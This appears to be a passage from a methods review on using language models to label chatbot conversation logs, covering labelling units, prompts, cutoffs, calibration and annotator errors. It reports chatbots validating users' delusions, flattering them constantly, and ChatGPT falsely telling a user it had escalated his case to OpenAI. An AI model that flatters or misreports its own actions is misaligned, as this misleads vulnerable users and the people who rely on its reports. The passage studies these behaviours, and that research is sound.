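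Researchers can also count the users who show a behaviour at least once. Moore and colleagues write that all 19 logs contained messages expressing romantic interest, but elsewhere that 15 of the 19 participants expressed it. Both can be true if only the chatbot expressed it in the other four logs, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Counts of this kind are very sensitive to mistakes in long logs. An annotator that wrongly flags one message in a thousand will almost certainly flag at least one by mistake in a log of 5,000. A claim that every participant did something is therefore weak unless a person has read the flagged messages or the researchers require more than one flagged message per participant.

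The companion conversations that Chu and colleagues studied show how far a few long transcripts can dominate:

| Chatbot | Conversations | Total messages | Mean length | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 98 | 6,304 | 64 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 386 | 14,386 | 37 | 30 |
| Replika | 47 | 26,492 | 564 | 30 |

The median conversation was about equally long on all three. But Replika supplied 9% of the conversations and 56% of the messages, and most of those messages came from a few very long transcripts. A rate over all Replika messages would mainly describe a few users' relationships with the app. Chu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their Replika evidence as 47 conversations rather than 26,000 messages.

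### Anthropic's study of whole conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) labelled 1.5 million whole consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, more than any study of donated logs could collect. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions that go against their values.

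A transcript rarely reveals what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They rated three forms of it on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe:

| Form | Example of a severe case | Usual course of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | Gets worse |
| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | Stays about the same |
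| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Stays about the same |

They used the same scale for four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and the user's vulnerability.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then read and rated each remaining conversation. When it rated the potential for harm as moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as the user expressing regret.

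The researchers then used Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without people reading them. Claude Opus wrote a short description of the relevant behaviour in each conversation. Software converted each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar descriptions, and grouped the descriptions accordingly. A model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations, and the researchers read the summaries.

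Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two forms was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Since software made up about 40% of conversations, the overall rates depend heavily on how much people use Claude to write code.

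Signs of harm that had already happened were even rarer, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may never return to say so.

Reading whole conversations let the annotator follow a belief as it grew. One group summary describes users who moved from a first suspicion to elaborate stories of surveillance over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, while Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Message labels could have been used to count the confirmations, but they would not have shown the story expanding. The evidence that such conversations usually get worse is indirect, because a model described the conversations, a model summarised the descriptions, and Claude Opus categorised the summaries. The researchers noticed during development that summaries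 were not always faithful to the conversations.

The study also shows what a conversation label can lose. The rating for authority was meant for users who submit to Claude, but it also picked up users who made Claude submit to them, for instance by having it call them "Master". This reversed relationship was the second most common of the five kinds of relationship in the flagged conversations. A label on each message would have had to specify who was deferring to whom.

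A similar problem affects the study's finding about user ratings. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average. But Sharma and colleagues treat each rating as applying to the whole conversation, so users may have liked something other than the disempowering replies.

For privacy reasons, the researchers examined each conversation separately. A delusion that grows over fifty conversations may therefore look mild in each one. The researchers also cannot tell whether the severe cases came from many users or from a few who returned every day, so a rate of one in 1,300 conversations does not mean that one in 1,300 people were affected.

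The reported accuracy is also hard to interpret. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but on a four-level scale this measure treats "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing, and the headline rates depend on that distinction. The first filter dropped just over a tenth of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture and should not be used for precise estimates.

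### The OpenAI and MIT classifiers

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, combined labels at different levels. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, wrote 25 classifiers, each a single question that a language model answers about a conversation or part of it. Five apply to the whole conversation and cover loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. The other 20 are narrower. Twelve are about a user's message, six are about a chatbot's message, and two are about a user's message together with the reply. One of these 20 questions is whether the chatbot calls the user by a pet name such as "sweetie".

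The software gives the model a narrow question only if the model answered yes to a related broad one. Otherwise it records a no. This saves a lot of computing, since most conversations with ChatGPT have little emotional content. But if a chatbot calls someone "sweetie" while fixing a spreadsheet, the software may skip the question about pet names and record a no.

If any message gets a yes, the whole conversation counts as a yes. Long conversations are therefore more likely to count, partly because they give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. Phang and colleagues tested a correction for conversations with at least K labelled messages, where K is the length of a standard conversation:

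adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here N is the number of labelled messages, m is the number flagged, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The score is the probability that K messages drawn at random from the conversation would include at least one flagged message. If K is 10, one flagged message gives a ten-message conversation a score of 1 and a 100-message conversation a score of 0.1. With five flagged messages, the longer conversation scores about 0.42.

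The correction suits behaviours that matter because they are frequent, such as flattery, but it would be a poor choice for rare and serious ones. If a chatbot explains a method of self-harm once in 100 messages, that should count as a full case, not a tenth of one.

The team applied the correction to data from a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The heaviest users' scores fell relative to the others', but people who used ChatGPT more still triggered the classifiers more often. The paper's main results are uncorrected percentages of conversations. A companion paper on the same trial reports percentages of messages, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

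In a separate analysis of more than three million ChatGPT conversations, the model judged each conversation as a whole, even for the narrow questions, and no person read the conversations. OpenAI could link them to accounts, so the researchers could also compare users, which Sharma and colleagues could not do. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. The classifiers fired regularly for the top tenth of these users, and for a few people they fired in more than half of their conversations.

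An average over the platform would have hidden this small group. The researchers also fitted a trend line to each user's daily rates and found that most were flat or falling, with a minority rising. They could not tell whether the chatbot or something in the person's life caused the rises. People entered the study only after a day of very heavy use, so the data don't include any increase before that day.

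### Steven Adler's analysis of one user's transcripts

Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for nearly a month in 2025 and came to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. With his permission, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. They run to more than a million words, and Adler applied some of the published classifiers to them. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement", according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Futurism reports that more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique.

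Neither label is among the 25 classifiers described above, so both probably come from the expanded set of 53 that the OpenAI and MIT team released at the same time.

Message labels were the right choice for this case. If one flagged message were enough to flag a whole conversation, a conversation in which ChatGPT agreed almost constantly would count the same as one with a single agreeable reply. The percentages show how much of the transcripts was flagged, but not how unusual that is, because a classifier for agreement might also flag many replies in an ordinary conversation about cooking. Adler's results would be more informative alongside the same percentages for some ordinary users.

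Fortune (2025) reports Adler's view that OpenAI should have been able to flag some of this behaviour as it happened. A percentage for the whole sample can't show how early a warning would have come. Labels on every message, in date order, could show whether the agreement was constant from the first day or grew as Brooks became more convinced.

### How many earlier messages to show

An annotator labelling individual messages usually still needs to see what came before. "Yes, tell them tonight" could be good advice or encouragement to act on a delusion. Moore and colleagues showed the annotator three earlier messages, and Chu and colleagues showed up to four. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* gives the annotator the entire preceding conversation for judging whether a user is forming a one-sided emotional bond with the chatbot.

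Including all earlier messages as context requires much more processing as conversations get longer. The longest conversation in Moore and colleagues' data has 5,067 messages. Labelling it with three context messages per message means processing about 20,000 messages for each code, counting repeats, compared with nearly 13 million when all earlier messages are included.

Chu and colleagues also tried 8, 12 and 16 earlier messages and found that label agreement and their main results changed little. This is good evidence that four earlier messages are enough for their categories, which mostly describe what a reply does, such as giving advice or asking a question. It is weaker evidence for codes about delusions or roleplay, because a story may have begun long before the last 16 messages.

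Comparing the model with human coders may not expose the problem. Moore and colleagues' coders were given the same three earlier messages as the model, so both could make the same mistake. A better test would be to have someone who has read the whole log label a sample of messages, and see how often the extra context changes the label.

Sometimes even the full log doesn't give a coder enough information to label a message. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report his experience to OpenAI, it told him it would escalate the conversation internally, and later that it had submitted several critical flags. Adler checked with OpenAI, which confirmed that ChatGPT had no such function. Moore and colleagues have a code for chatbots that misrepresent their abilities, but to apply it to a message like this, a coder must know what the product could do at the time.

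### Preparing the transcripts

Keeping only one branch of each ChatGPT conversation, as Moore and colleagues did, can bias the results. Suppose the user with the idea about tides gets two sceptical replies, asks for another each time, and continues only after the third reply praises the idea. The branch that continues contains only the reply with praise, although two of the chatbot's three replies were sceptical.

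To study how a conversation unfolded, researchers need a single path through the conversation tree, and the context messages have to come from the same path as the target message. To study how a chatbot tends to respond, they should also label the discarded replies, since the user may well have read them. Repeated requests for a new reply may also be worth recording, because they can show a user searching for the answer they want.

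Phang and colleagues note that people may put several questions into one typed message but ask them one at a time when speaking. The same discussion can therefore produce more messages by voice than by text, and a rate per message could differ between the two even if the chatbot behaved the same way. For this reason, they measured ChatGPT use in minutes.

Pasted text makes it unclear who said what, which message labels are mainly meant to record. One of Moore and colleagues' participants asked the chatbot for a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted the answer into several new conversations. The export lists each copy as a user message, so an annotator could attribute the chatbot's description of itself as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy" to the user, once for every copy.

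Software can find many such cases by searching each user message for long passages that the chatbot wrote earlier. Text from elsewhere, such as an article or a friend's letter, is harder to detect. A user might paste a letter in which a friend says they want to die, and ask how to reply. The annotator needs the letter as context, but should apply a code for the user's own suicidal thoughts only to what the user wrote. Researchers can mark the pasted part as quotation or, if they can't separate it from the user's own words, leave the message out and report how many they removed.

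## What the language model is asked to do

After preparing the transcripts, researchers have to turn each code into a request that a language model can answer. The wording of the request, the form of the answer and the model's settings all affect the labels, so two teams could apply the same codebook to the same messages and report different rates.

### One message through the annotator

The chatbot's reply about the tides was, "It's more than good. People will look back on tonight as the night oceanography changed, and I feel lucky to have been here." To find out whether this reply implies that the chatbot is sentient, Moore and colleagues would send the model a single text, the prompt. It contains the task, the code's definition, examples of messages that do and do not qualify, up to three earlier messages, and the target message.

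The definition and examples give the model the same rules that the human coders use. The earlier messages show what words like "it" and "here" refer to. The instructions tell the model to judge only the target message and to use the earlier ones only when the target's meaning is unclear. Otherwise the model might flag a user's thanks just because the chatbot's claim appears in the message above.

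The model has to return three things in a fixed order, starting with a short rationale. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so the rationale can affect the score only if it comes first. Even so, the rationale is not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) warn in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that a model's stated reasoning sometimes contradicts its label.

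The model then gives exact quotes from the target that support its decision, here "I feel lucky to have been here". A human checker can use the quotes to find the relevant passage, and a program can confirm that the words occur in the target. The instruction to "extract all instances" of the behaviour may encourage the model to find some, but it can return an empty list.

The last item is a score from 0 to 10. A 0 means the behaviour is clearly absent, a 5 that the case is borderline, and a 10 that the behaviour is strongly and unambiguously present. The cutoff for this code is 7, so if the model gives the reply an 8, the software flags the message. The fixed format lets software read millions of such answers, and formatting errors affected only 120 of the 391,562 messages.

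### Where to put the cutoff

Moore and colleagues used a cutoff of seven for 16 codes and nine for the other 12, including all eight codes about self-harm and violence. They chose the higher cutoff to minimize false flags.

The earlier invented example, with 1,000 chatbot messages of which 50 show the behaviour, illustrates the cost. Suppose its figures came from a cutoff of seven, and the researchers then try two others:

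| Cutoff | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 146 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 7 | 80 | 40 | 50% | 80% |
| 9 | 28 | 24 | 86% | 48% |

Raising the cutoff from seven to nine removes 36 false flags but misses 16 more real cases. The share of flagged messages falls from 8% to 2.8%, while the true prevalence is 5%. A higher cutoff cannot raise recall. It usually raises precision, but not if the model gives its highest scores to the wrong messages.

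A high cutoff makes sense when nobody will check the flags. When people will read every flagged message, a lower cutoff is often better, because they can remove false flags but cannot recover messages they never see. Moore and colleagues read every message flagged for a user's suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69 of 81. Their cutoff was 9, so they did not do the same for messages that scored 7 or 8, and the true number may well be higher than 69.

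Different cutoffs also complicate comparisons between codes. A chatbot's expression of friendship needed a score of nine to count, but a user's needed only a seven, so part of any difference between the two rates could come from the cutoffs.

### Why a score of nine does not mean 90%

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the annotator is right, so that about 90% of the messages rated as 90% likely to show a behaviour do show it. Moore and colleagues assume only that the score gives a rough idea of the model's confidence, and even that is uncertain, because they ask the model how strongly the message shows the behaviour, not how likely the label is to be right. A chatbot that says "I suppose I'm a little fond of you" expresses a weak feeling, but a coder could be quite certain that it expresses one.

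The number is also just a likely continuation of the text, and the model has no count of its past successes to base it on. A true probability would have to take into account how common the behaviour is in the logs, and the model doesn't have that information.

People read every flagged message for two codes, which allows a rough check of the scores. All of those messages had scored 9 or 10, so at least 90% should have been correct if the scores were probabilities out of ten. In fact, 85% were correct for suicidal thoughts and 62% for violent thoughts. The scores were therefore too high for both codes, and the same score corresponded to a different level of accuracy for each.

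The form of the answer can also change a model's judgement. Camuffo and colleagues asked three OpenAI models whether one business plan was better than another, using a yes/no question, a five-point scale and a probability from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered no to the yes/no question but leaned towards yes on both scales. Another model, o4-mini, was fairly consistent. The test used only one pair of texts.

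Researchers can calibrate the scores by reading a sample of messages at each score and recording the share that shows the behaviour. If they find the behaviour in 30 of 50 messages that scored 8, a score of 8 means about a 60% chance that the behaviour is present. They have to do this separately for each code, and the result may not hold for another model, prompt or set of conversations.

### One code at a time, or all at once

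The three teams whose codebooks appeared above configured their annotators differently:

| | Moore and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Chu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Codes per request | One | One | All those for the user, or all those for the chatbot |
| Examples in the prompt | Up to 12 | None or seven | None |
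| Answer | Rationale, quotes and score | Yes or no | One category |
| Temperature | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about one code at a time leaves room for a full definition and examples, but it takes many requests. At one second per request, the 5.5 million judgements estimated earlier for Moore and colleagues' logs would take 63 days if run one at a time, or eight days if run eight at a time. A model that reasons at length could plausibly take ten seconds per request, and the job would then take 79 days even with eight requests running at once. Most of the text sent is repetition, since each definition is sent nearly 200,000 times.

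Asking about all the relevant codes together would reduce the number of requests to 391,562, a fourteenth of the total, but the answers might affect each other. For example, a model that has just marked a reply as romantic might be more likely to mark it as claiming sentience. Camuffo and colleagues warn of this effect when a model scores several criteria together, and recommend trying it both together and separately and comparing the results.

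Chu and colleagues had good reason to show the model all the categories, because it had to choose the best one. They labelled user and chatbot messages in separate passes so that the labels for one side would not influence the labels for the other. If the model had just labelled a user as distressed, it might have been more likely to label the reply as comforting. Separate passes reduce this risk but do not remove it, because the model is still given the user's message as context.

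### Examples and reasoning

Examples can show a model where a boundary lies, but the model may copy their superficial features. Chu and colleagues left examples out for that reason. Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of examples by giving each model either none or seven, two that showed the behaviour and five that did not. They never used examples from the user whose message the model was labelling, because the model could have picked up that person's way of writing.

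They report the results as F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An annotator with 50% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 0.62. Averaged over models and codes, F1 was 0.59 without examples and 0.64 with randomly chosen ones. With examples on which the human coders had agreed most strongly, it was only 0.60, perhaps because clear cases do little to show a model how to label borderline ones.

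The effect of examples varies widely between codes, which the average doesn't show. With random examples, Gemma's F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.83 on the code for users who describe the chatbot as part of their identity, but fell from 0.71 to 0.63 on the code for users who are hurt after a conflict with the chatbot. A team therefore can't assume that examples will help with a particular code.

Many recent models can also reason at length before answering. Moore and colleagues switched this off, although their prompt still makes the model write a few words of reasoning as a rationale. Nguyen and colleagues tried both settings and found that reasoning raised the average F1 by only about 0.01 for each of the three models. The effect again varied by code. GLM's F1 for emotional dependence rose from 0.46 to 0.73, while Gemma's F1 for users who call the chatbot irreplaceable fell from 0.96 to 0.91.

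In these test sets, one message in five showed the behaviour, a far higher share than in the real conversations. The figures are useful for comparing settings, but precision, and therefore F1, would be lower on a full set of logs.

### Temperature

A language model gives every possible next piece of text a raw score, z, and converts these scores into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(z_t / T) / Σ exp(z_s / T)

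The sum runs over all possible pieces of text s, and T is the temperature. Suppose the model is about to write its score, and the only realistic options are 6 and 7, with raw scores of 2.0 and 1.5. At temperature 1, the model writes 6 about 62% of the time and 7 about 38% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the split is about 73% to 27%. At temperature 0, the software takes the option with the highest raw score, so the answer is always 6.

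With a cutoff of seven, the software would flag this message in 38% of runs at temperature 1 and in none at temperature 0. The lower setting makes the label more consistent between runs but no more likely to be right. Random variation matters little when counting a common behaviour, because changes in the label in both directions partly cancel out over thousands of messages. It matters more when a code has only a few dozen flags, or when someone wants to quote a particular message.

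Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical results either. Camuffo and colleagues put the same question to GPT-4o 100 times and recorded the probability of one of its two possible answers. The probability ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and the range persisted at temperature 0 because of small rounding differences in the hardware. The same answer was more likely every time, but if the two probabilities had been closer, a shift of this size could have changed the answer.

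### Rewording the prompt

Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can produce different labels. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) tried 20 equivalent prompts on a simple task, deciding what type of answer a question calls for. Agreement between pairs of prompts varied by more than 40 percentage points.

The effect was smaller in *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), where a model rated work tasks by their exposure to automation. The researchers tested three rewordings of the prompt on 1,000 tasks, keeping all the rules and numerical thresholds the same. The yes/no label for exposure matched the original for 84 to 89% of tasks, while the underlying rating stayed within one level of the original for 96 to 98%. So a small change in a rating can reverse the label when the rating is close to the cutoff. The sample contained equal numbers of tasks from each level, and agreement could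 be higher in a collection with fewer borderline cases. However, one model wrote all three rewordings, so they may have been more alike than prompts from different research teams.

Camuffo and colleagues report much larger effects. They asked a model which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. Rearranging the clauses of the question changed the share of answers favouring one plan by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings, while replacing words with synonyms made little difference. Telling the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of the startup's founder changed the share by 85 points. These results all come from one pair of texts, so they are weak evidence of the usual size of the effect.

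Nakamura and colleagues found that assigning the model a role mattered little compared with giving it explicit classification rules. The two findings are compatible because the business question did not define success, so the role was one of the few clues to what the answer should be based on. A detailed codebook leaves much less to infer.

For most of their models, Nakamura and colleagues also found that small changes to the prompt had more effect on texts the human coders disagreed on. A team can therefore use rewording as a test, running several versions of its prompt on a sample and having people read the messages whose labels change. *Large Language Model Hacking* included at least five wordings per task, because the choice of wording can alter a study's statistical conclusions.

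Testing every message this way is rarely practical. For yes/no labels, Camuffo and colleagues recommend running at least three wordings ten times each. This would take about 164 million requests for all of Moore and colleagues' judgements, but 168,000 for a sample of 200 messages per code.

### Changing the model

To see how much their labels depended on the model, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 relabel a fifth of the conversations with the same prompts. Its labels matched Gemini's 86.5% of the time for users and 75.6% of the time for chatbots. Changing the model altered far more labels than quadrupling the number of context messages did. The main results held despite these differences.

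Switching to a newer model from the same company can have a similar effect. On Camuffo and colleagues' pair of business plans, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answer only 35% of the time. Two versions of Gemini agreed 75% of the time. These models are now old and the test was narrow, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But a team that changes versions can't assume its earlier checks still hold.

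Fang and colleagues point out that companies can alter a model on their servers without telling users, and can withdraw older versions. If the model changed halfway through labelling a set of logs, participants whose messages were labelled later could appear to behave differently. Labelling the messages in random order would spread the effect of the change across all participants. Moore and colleagues and Chu and colleagues both used a preview version of Gemini, a kind of release that companies often replace quickly.

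Combining models makes a study less dependent on any one of them. Nguyen and colleagues took the majority vote of their three models. With random examples, the vote reached an F1 of 0.91 for the code about identity, while the individual models scored between 0.60 and 0.83. For other codes, the best single model did as well as the vote or better, and the vote also missed the two codes that every model had missed.

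### Privacy and local models

When researchers use a model on a company's servers, they send that company their participants' conversations. To avoid this, Nguyen and colleagues used only open models, whose files anyone can download, and ran them on computers they controlled. Their participants had agreed to further analysis and to the publication of excerpts, but the team felt that this consent did not settle whether to send such sensitive material to a company.

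Chu and colleagues used Gemini on companion conversations that appear to come from the same collection of donated chats. The two teams chose differently, so the participants' consent did not determine the choice.

Moore and colleagues also used Gemini, after running software that replaced names, email addresses and telephone numbers in the logs with invented ones. This protects participants from casual identification, but the details of someone's life can still identify them. Several participants had already appeared in news reports, and a reader who knew the coverage might recognise a particular invention or a planned wedding to a chatbot character.

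To run a model locally, the team needs suitable hardware and someone to maintain it, and its computers may process fewer requests at once than a company's servers. Quality is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In Nakamura and colleagues' tests on political texts, medium-sized and large open models performed about as well as the leading closed ones. Very small models are riskier. Two older models, each with about seven billion parameters, got worse when the researchers made their vague codebook clearer and more detailed. By comparison, Nguyen and colleagues' Gemma model has 31 billion parameters.

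A local model also stays the same until the team replaces it, which makes the labelling easier to repeat.

### What a study must record

To repeat the labelling, another team needs the exact model version, the dates it ran, and the complete prompt. The prompt includes the definitions, the examples and their order, and the layout of the context messages. The team also needs the temperature, the reasoning setting, the cutoff for each code, and the rule for handling answers the software could not read.

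Nguyen and colleagues list most of this, including the exact model files, the limit on answer length and the seed that fixed the random choices. They left some settings at the software's defaults, which can change between versions, so researchers should also record the software version. Researchers should also report how many prompts they tried. Camuffo and colleagues compare trying prompts until one gives the desired result to p-hacking, in which researchers keep changing an analysis until it yields a statistically significant finding.

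Moore and colleagues have published their codebook, prompt and code, but not the full logs, which would expose the participants. Others can therefore apply the tool to new conversations but can't rerun the original labelling. If a team can safely share the raw scores with the yes/no labels, readers can at least see how a different cutoff changes the results.

A team that expects to keep using its annotator should also set aside a fixed sample of messages and relabel it after every change of model or software. If the labels on that sample change, a rise or fall in the new figures may come from the annotator.

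## The errors language models make as annotators

An LLM annotator's mistakes are often in the same direction. They can be caused by the model, the prompt, or information missing from the message. Identifying the cause matters because a clearer definition will fix only some mistakes.

### Too many flags

To check their model's labels, Moore and colleagues drew ten random messages for each of their 28 codes and had three people label each one. The human majority applied the code in 25 of these 280 cases and the model in 49, with 19 in common. The model therefore applied the code in 30 cases where the majority had not, and missed six where the majority had, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

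Close calls explain only part of the excess. Of the messages that the majority rejected, only 22 had a yes from one of the three people. Even if the model flagged all 22, at least eight of its 30 extra flags fell on messages that all three people had rejected.

One likely cause is that a model interprets a category's name too broadly. Chen, Tauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries*, tested this on recordings by people who tended to believe others meant them harm. Two clinical psychologists labelled the transcripts for types of delusion, and a third expert settled their disagreements. Three open models then labelled 122 of the transcripts, with increasingly detailed prompts.

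Given only the category names, the models found 75 to 89% of the delusion types that the experts had marked, but 52 to 60% of the models' labels were correct. Adding definitions, exclusion rules and examples raised the share of correct labels to between 67 and 75%.

The same additions made the labels for emotions worse. F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.77–0.81 to 0.69–0.77. People rarely name their feelings in a diary, and Chen and colleagues suspect that strict rules kept the models from inferring them as a human reader would. Rules also don't guarantee precision. Moore and colleagues' prompt contained exclusions and examples, but the model still flagged about twice as many messages as the human annotators did.

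### Too few flags

Gemini made the opposite error in the study of companion chatbots by Chu and colleagues. Two of the researchers labelled 300 exchanges to check its labels. Gemini found only 29% of the replies that one researcher had labelled as pushing back, setting a boundary or referring the user elsewhere, and 34% of those the other had. When Gemini chose this category, it was right 85 to 92% of the time. It labelled most of the missed replies as emotional validation. The researchers therefore treat their rates of pushback and referral as lower bounds.

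Pushback from a chatbot can be very gentle, as in one of the codebook's examples, "It sounds like you are carrying the guilt for a mistake they made." The reply opens sympathetically but disputes the user's view of who is to blame. The codebook's definition explicitly includes subtle pushback, but Gemini's prompt leaves those words out, which may explain some of the replies it missed.

A second model's labels support the idea that Gemini missed many cases. Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled all the GPT-4.1 conversations without seeing Gemini's labels. It put 2.9% of the chatbot's messages in this category in the first week and 6.0% in the fourth, compared with Gemini's 1% and 2.5%. The gap is roughly the size we would expect if Gemini found about a third of the real cases. Both models found the rise over the four weeks.

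Because of the missed replies, real challenges may have made up more of this rise than the 8% the study found. That figure covers only the messages that Gemini put in the category. The prompt told Gemini to give referrals to professionals priority over everything else in a reply, so it probably missed gentle challenges more often than referrals.

Even a tiny error rate can mean many missed cases when the "no" category is large. Claude also checked the roughly 10,800 chatbot messages in the catch-all category and found behaviour resembling pushback in 1.56% of them. That is about 170 messages, compared with only about 500 in the pushback category itself, though Chu and colleagues consider the rate too low to matter.

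### Familiar words in the wrong place

Language models can mislabel a message that shares a code's vocabulary but doesn't meet its definition. In Moore and colleagues' logs, the model counted "Roger that, Commander Data" as the chatbot expressing a bond with the user, though the message doesn't mention a relationship. It also flagged a message containing "It's proof" for dismissing contrary evidence, although the message contained none. The model flagged a third message for encouraging violence because it was about blowing up imaginary worlds with quantum physics and mentioned a button and an accidental launch. The researchers call that case borderline.

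In all three cases, one of the three human coders also said yes, so people make this mistake too. But a model repeats it across hundreds of thousands of messages, and some codes make it more likely. The code for metaphysical themes has "recursion", "spiral" and "emergence" in its name, so its definition has to exclude a user who is stuck on recursion in programming and one who likes spiral lollipops.

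Researchers can test whether a model is responding to suspicious words rather than applying the definition by writing pairs of messages that share those words, only one of which meets the definition. If the model flags both, it is probably responding to the words.

### Fiction and euphemism

One example in Moore and colleagues' codebook shows how fiction can mislead an annotator. A user writes about a device meant to put out more energy than it takes in. On its own, the message looks like a sincere belief in something physically impossible. The chatbot's previous message, in which a Dr. Katie Key recoils, shows that the user is speaking as a character. The researchers do not report how often their model got such cases wrong.

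Chu and colleagues required the annotating model to put the chatbot's reply in the catch-all category if the conversation was clearly heavy roleplay, even if the reply asked a question or agreed with the user. This rule keeps comforting words between two characters from counting as support. But some people talk about real troubles through a character, and the rule could remove the chatbot's responses to them from the results.

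A rough check suggests that Gemini missed few distressed users altogether. Claude reviewed the messages that Gemini had labelled as not vulnerable, including roleplay, and found possible signs of vulnerability in 0.72% of them. This is about 110 messages, compared with nearly 8,000 that Gemini had labelled as vulnerable. No person read all the messages Claude reviewed, so the figure leaves out any signs that both models missed.

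Language models miss some euphemistic messages because the words that would trigger the code are absent. Moore and colleagues mention difficulty with the many euphemisms for suicide as a weakness of automatic tools. Their code requires an explicit statement, yet one message they confirmed by hand reads "I don't want to be here anymore." Most readers would understand it, but it is hardly explicit, so a model could reasonably reject it under the written rule.

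Nobody knows how many such messages the annotator missed, because people checked almost none of the messages it did not flag for this code. Searching the unflagged messages for known euphemisms would find some of the misses, but not those with unfamiliar wording.

### Gaps filled from memory

When a message lacks the information needed to assign a code, the correct answer is "can't tell". A model may instead answer from what it learned in training. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, measured how often this happens.

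For each of 995 people whose Wikipedia biographies were among the most viewed, the researchers wrote short texts about an ordinary person with the same name. They also used the same texts with control names, including an invented one. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to label the person's occupation, age group, country and gender from the text alone, or answer that an attribute could not be determined.

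Some texts contradicted the celebrity's life, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, and no model answered from memory in these cases. Other texts left the facts out. Gemini and Claude always declined to give an occupation, age or country for these, but Luna sometimes answered from memory. When a text said only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden, Luna gave her occupation as entertainment. It supplied the remembered occupation for 17.0% of the famous names, the age group for 14.9% and the country for 6.8%, but never did so for the invented names.

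In these cases, 98.6% of the specific labels Luna gave were true of the celebrity. Anyone checking them against an encyclopedia would have accepted nearly all of them, and a human coder who recognised the name might have made the same mistake.

One added sentence could make the problem much worse or remove it. Promising a bonus for every specific answer raised the figure for occupation from 17.0% to 29.3%. A warning that the project would drop inaccurate annotators raised it to 25.7%, although the warning sounds like a demand for care. A reminder that the person might only share a name with a public figure reduced it to zero, as did replacing the name with a placeholder. However, the reminder also lowered Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7% in texts that gave the answer.

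In chat logs, an annotator model's memory is more likely to cause errors about chatbots than about the people mentioned. Most of those people are unknown to any model, and Moore and colleagues had replaced the names. When deciding whether a chatbot misrepresented its abilities, for example, the annotator could rely on an outdated memory of what the product did. This is a guess by analogy, but Moore and colleagues' prompt would do little to prevent such errors, because it requires a score and has no option for "cannot tell".

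### Specialised categories

Some codes come from a theory that people need training to apply. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) used a linguistic theory that divides evaluative language into expressions of feeling, judgements of people's behaviour, and assessments of things. Twenty-four students labelled the sentences of 22 TED talks, two per talk. An experienced linguist labelled 440 of the sentences to serve as the reference.

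The students often disagreed. One thought the sentence "I think it's been a weird 100 years" judged people, and another thought it assessed a thing. It assesses a thing, because the speaker is describing the years, but "weird" more often describes people. Fatigue may also have contributed. One student marked "we got really badly lost" as containing no evaluation.

The models' labels came closer to the linguist's, reaching an F1 of 0.77 after extra training on labelled examples. This is encouraging for difficult codes, although the score measures agreement with only one person's reading. However, the models were bad at recognising hard cases. Annotators could mark sentences as ambiguous, but the model and the linguist marked none of the same ones. A team that asks a model to set aside difficult messages for human review may therefore get the wrong ones.

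### When the model is right and the people are wrong

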